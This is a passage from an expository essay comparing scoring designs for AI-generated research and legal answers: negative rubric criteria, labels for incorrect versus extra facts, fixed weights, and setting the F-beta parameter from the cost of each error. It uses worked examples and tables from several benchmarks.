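Chen and colleagues tested the scores with three judge models, two of which ranked all 14 systems identically. That makes the ranking less likely to depend on one judge, but it doesn't show that readers would weight the tiers or the contradictions the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and checks, which people then revised. If the drafts favoured facts that Gemini tends to mention, changing the judge would not remove Gemini's advantage.

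The contradiction penalty applies only to statements that conflict with a check, so a false statement about something the checks don't cover doesn't affect the score.

### Deducting points for named faults

In two benchmarks from the company Scale AI, experts write down specific faults in advance. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks, with weights from −5 to 5. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) has 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with weights from −10 to 10. A negatively weighted criterion describes something a good answer should not do. For example, one criterion in *PRBench* deducts points for discussing a section of the US tax code that is irrelevant to the question.

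Both use the same basic formula:

Score = (points earned − points deducted) ÷ total points available

Suppose a legal question has positive criteria worth 10, 7 and 3 points, and a criterion worth −8 for stating a filing deadline that is too late. An answer that meets the first two criteria scores 17/20, or 0.85. If it also gives the late deadline, it scores 9/20, or 0.45. Under DeCE, the same error in an answer with ten claims would lower precision by only 0.10, however harmful it might be.

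Under a rubric with negative criteria, an answer loses points only for listed faults, so a correct precedent that the expert did not think of is not penalised. This directly addresses the problem of an incomplete reference. However, while DeCE treats any claim as wrong unless the gold answer supports it, a rubric with negative criteria treats a claim as harmless unless an expert foresaw the fault, so an invented case that nobody foresaw also goes unpenalised.

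Negative criteria also make average scores harder to compare. Rewording "gives the correct deadline" as "gives the wrong deadline" takes points out of the denominator and adds a possible deduction. Akyürek and colleagues therefore compare categories of criteria with a second score, which adds the largest possible deduction to both the numerator and the denominator. In the example, the answer with the late deadline would score (9 + 8) ÷ (20 + 8), or 0.61. A blank answer would score 8 ÷ 28, or 0.29, for avoiding the fault, so this version is less suitable as a headline score.

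Judge models apply these criteria about as consistently as people do. On 101 PRBench tasks, the two best judges had an average Cohen's κ of about 0.60 with the experts, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The experts had a κ of 0.59 with each other. Sharma and colleagues found that adding short examples to the criteria improved agreement by one to three points on a 100-point scale, but having a language model rewrite the criteria at greater length lowered it by about 20.

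Longer reports still tended to score higher in ResearchRubrics, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the three systems. The researchers could not tell how much of this came from useful content and how much from a bias towards length.

Agreement on single criteria doesn't show whether negative criteria bring the total score closer to people's overall judgement. *From Relevance to Utility* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly in a study of Yuanbao, Tencent's AI search engine. People chose the better of two sets of search results for 2,000 queries. The study then removed parts of the rubric one at a time and measured how often a model's choice matched the human one.

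| Scoring method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | 79.3% |
| All criteria weighted equally | 79.0% |
| No detailed sub-criteria | 74.3% |
| No negative criteria | 72.8% |
| No rubric | 68.7% |

Removing the negative criteria hurt performance more than any other single change. Removing the weights made almost no difference, and the 0.3-point change over 2,000 pairs could easily be chance. For this task, naming the faults was more useful than weighting the requirements by importance.

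The people judged sets of documents that a model would read before answering, not finished answers. They also considered whether the documents were current and authoritative, and an outdated page is an easy fault to name. Without the negative criteria, the rubric had no direct way to penalise bad material, so the result shows only that faults need some penalty. Lu and colleagues did not test whether negative criteria work better than precision.

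### Labelling incorrect and extra content separately

Experts can't foresee every false claim, but a judge model can at least separate claims that contradict the reference from those that the reference doesn't mention. *XQDT* does this for texts that describe structured data. It labels each fact in the data as correct, incorrect or omitted, and labels any other fact in the text as extra:

Precision = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect + extra)

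Recall = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect + omitted)

In the paper's example, the data hold five facts about Marie Curie. The text gets three right, wrongly says that she was born in Krakow and omits the year of her death. It also makes two claims which are not in the data, that she moved to Paris and that Pierre Curie was her husband. Precision is 3/6, or 0.50, recall is 3/5, or 0.60, and F1 is 0.55.

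Both extra facts are true. They count as errors because the task is to express only the given data, but a reader who wanted an accurate biography would have no reason to object to them. We can therefore use the example as a small test of the two remedies for an incomplete reference.

| Treatment | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|
| F1, extra facts counted as errors | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| F2, extra facts counted as errors | 0.50 | 0.58 |
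| F1, extra facts left out | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| F1, extra facts checked and accepted | 0.83 | 0.70 |

F2 barely changes the score, and it reduces the penalties for both Krakow and Paris. Separate labels let the evaluator keep the full penalty for Krakow and send only the two extra facts to an expert. If the text had instead included an invented move to Berlin, the label would still be "extra", and the expert would reject it.

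Labels therefore address the problem more directly than a high beta does, as long as the evaluator uses them. XQDT's precision score still combines incorrect and extra facts, so an evaluator who reports only that score gains nothing from the labels. LeMAJ's labels instead distinguish false points from irrelevant ones, which requires the judge model to determine whether each point is true.

Extra facts are also the hardest to label. In a test with planted errors, a Qwen3 model that the researchers had trained for the task had an F1 of 97% for incorrect facts, 97% for omitted facts and 81% for extra facts. GPT-5.1, working from a prompt, scored 78%, 82% and 18%. Part of the trained model's advantage probably comes from training on the same kinds of planted errors. Extra facts are harder for any model to detect because they match no item in the data, so the model has to extract them from the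 text and write them out. DeCE's judge model already lists every claim in an answer, which should make this easier, but someone would need to test how well it separates contradictions from additions.

### Fixed weights and weights based on cost

An evaluator can also abandon the F score and publish a plain weighted average. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ICBCBench*, do this for financial research reports:

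Score = 0.8 × expert rubric + 0.1 × citation support + 0.1 × source quality

A judge model scores each report against a 100-point rubric written by finance experts. Citation support is the share of cited statements that the linked source supports. Source quality covers how authoritative and recent the sources are.

These weights are easier to interpret than beta. Ten more points for citation support always add one point to the total, whereas the effect of a gain in precision on F-beta depends on the current precision and recall. But high scores in some areas can hide a failure in another. A report with 90 on the rubric, 90 for source quality and no supported citations would score 81, while the harmonic mean of the same three numbers would be zero.

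Li and colleagues explain that the weights prioritize analytical quality while still checking the factual basis. These priorities are reasonable, but they don't justify giving citations a weight of 10% instead of 20% or 30%. A valid claim can also count as unsupported in the citation score because its link fails to open.

Evaluators who want a firmer basis for the weights can start from the cost of each error. Daniel Berry, who studies tools for analysing software requirements, suggested comparing the time a person needs to find an item that a tool missed with the time needed to check an item that it returned. The F-beta formula shows how such a comparison translates into beta. When precision and recall count the same hits, it becomes:

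F-beta = (1 + β²) × hits ÷ ((1 + β²) × hits + β² × misses + false alarms)

In the F_β score, one miss counts as much as β² false alarms. If a lawyer needs 20 minutes to find a missing authority and five to reject an irrelevant one, a miss should count four times as much as a false alarm, so β should be 2.

The same reasoning can favour precision. Suppose the lawyer has a standard checklist and can spot a missing filing duty in five minutes, but needs 20 minutes to establish that a cited case does not support the claim. The ratio is then 1/4, so β should be 0.5. The ratio also accounts only for time, and a false claim the lawyer misses may reach the client.

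An incomplete gold answer lowers the effective beta, so an evaluator who sets beta by how serious each kind of error is would have to correct precision first. The formula is also only approximate for DeCE, which has no single count of hits.

Thomson Reuters's August 2026 report on the Thomson models recommends DeCE's approach to other fields, but its own tests of legal research reports score completeness and factuality separately and check claims against the cited sources. Separate scores remove the need to choose beta, and checking the sources avoids rejecting correct claims that an incomplete gold answer omits. Thomson Reuters has not argued for F2 by comparing the harm done by omissions and errors.

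The new expert evidence in that report covers what lawyers value and which legal AI systems they prefer, but not how closely DeCE's scores follow lawyers' judgements. The evidence on that still comes from the 2025 study.

### Where each design fits

The choice depends mainly on what the evaluator knows in advance and who can check the remaining claims.

| Design | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
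| F1@K | No gold answer exists, many different facts would be acceptable, and the evaluator can justify a target number |
| F1 against a supplied list | The user already has all the facts and wants a text that contains exactly those |
| Nugget recall alone | Answers have a strict length limit, and another measure covers false claims |
| Importance tiers and flexible lists | Some facts matter much more than others, or several alternatives would satisfy the same requirement |
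| Negative criteria | Experts can predict the most harmful mistakes |
| Separate labels for incorrect and extra claims | The reference is incomplete, and an expert can check at least a sample of the extra claims |
| Fixed weights | Users agree on their priorities, and no single failure makes the answer unusable |
| Beta based on costs | The evaluator can estimate the cost of each kind of error and trusts the precision score |

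An evaluator can combine several of these methods. For the California antitrust question, each filing duty could be a heavily weighted requirement, and giving too late a deadline could be a negative criterion. The judge model could set aside any precedents that aren't in the gold answer so that a lawyer can check them. The answer would then keep credit for valid precedents without a high beta and still lose points for invented ones.
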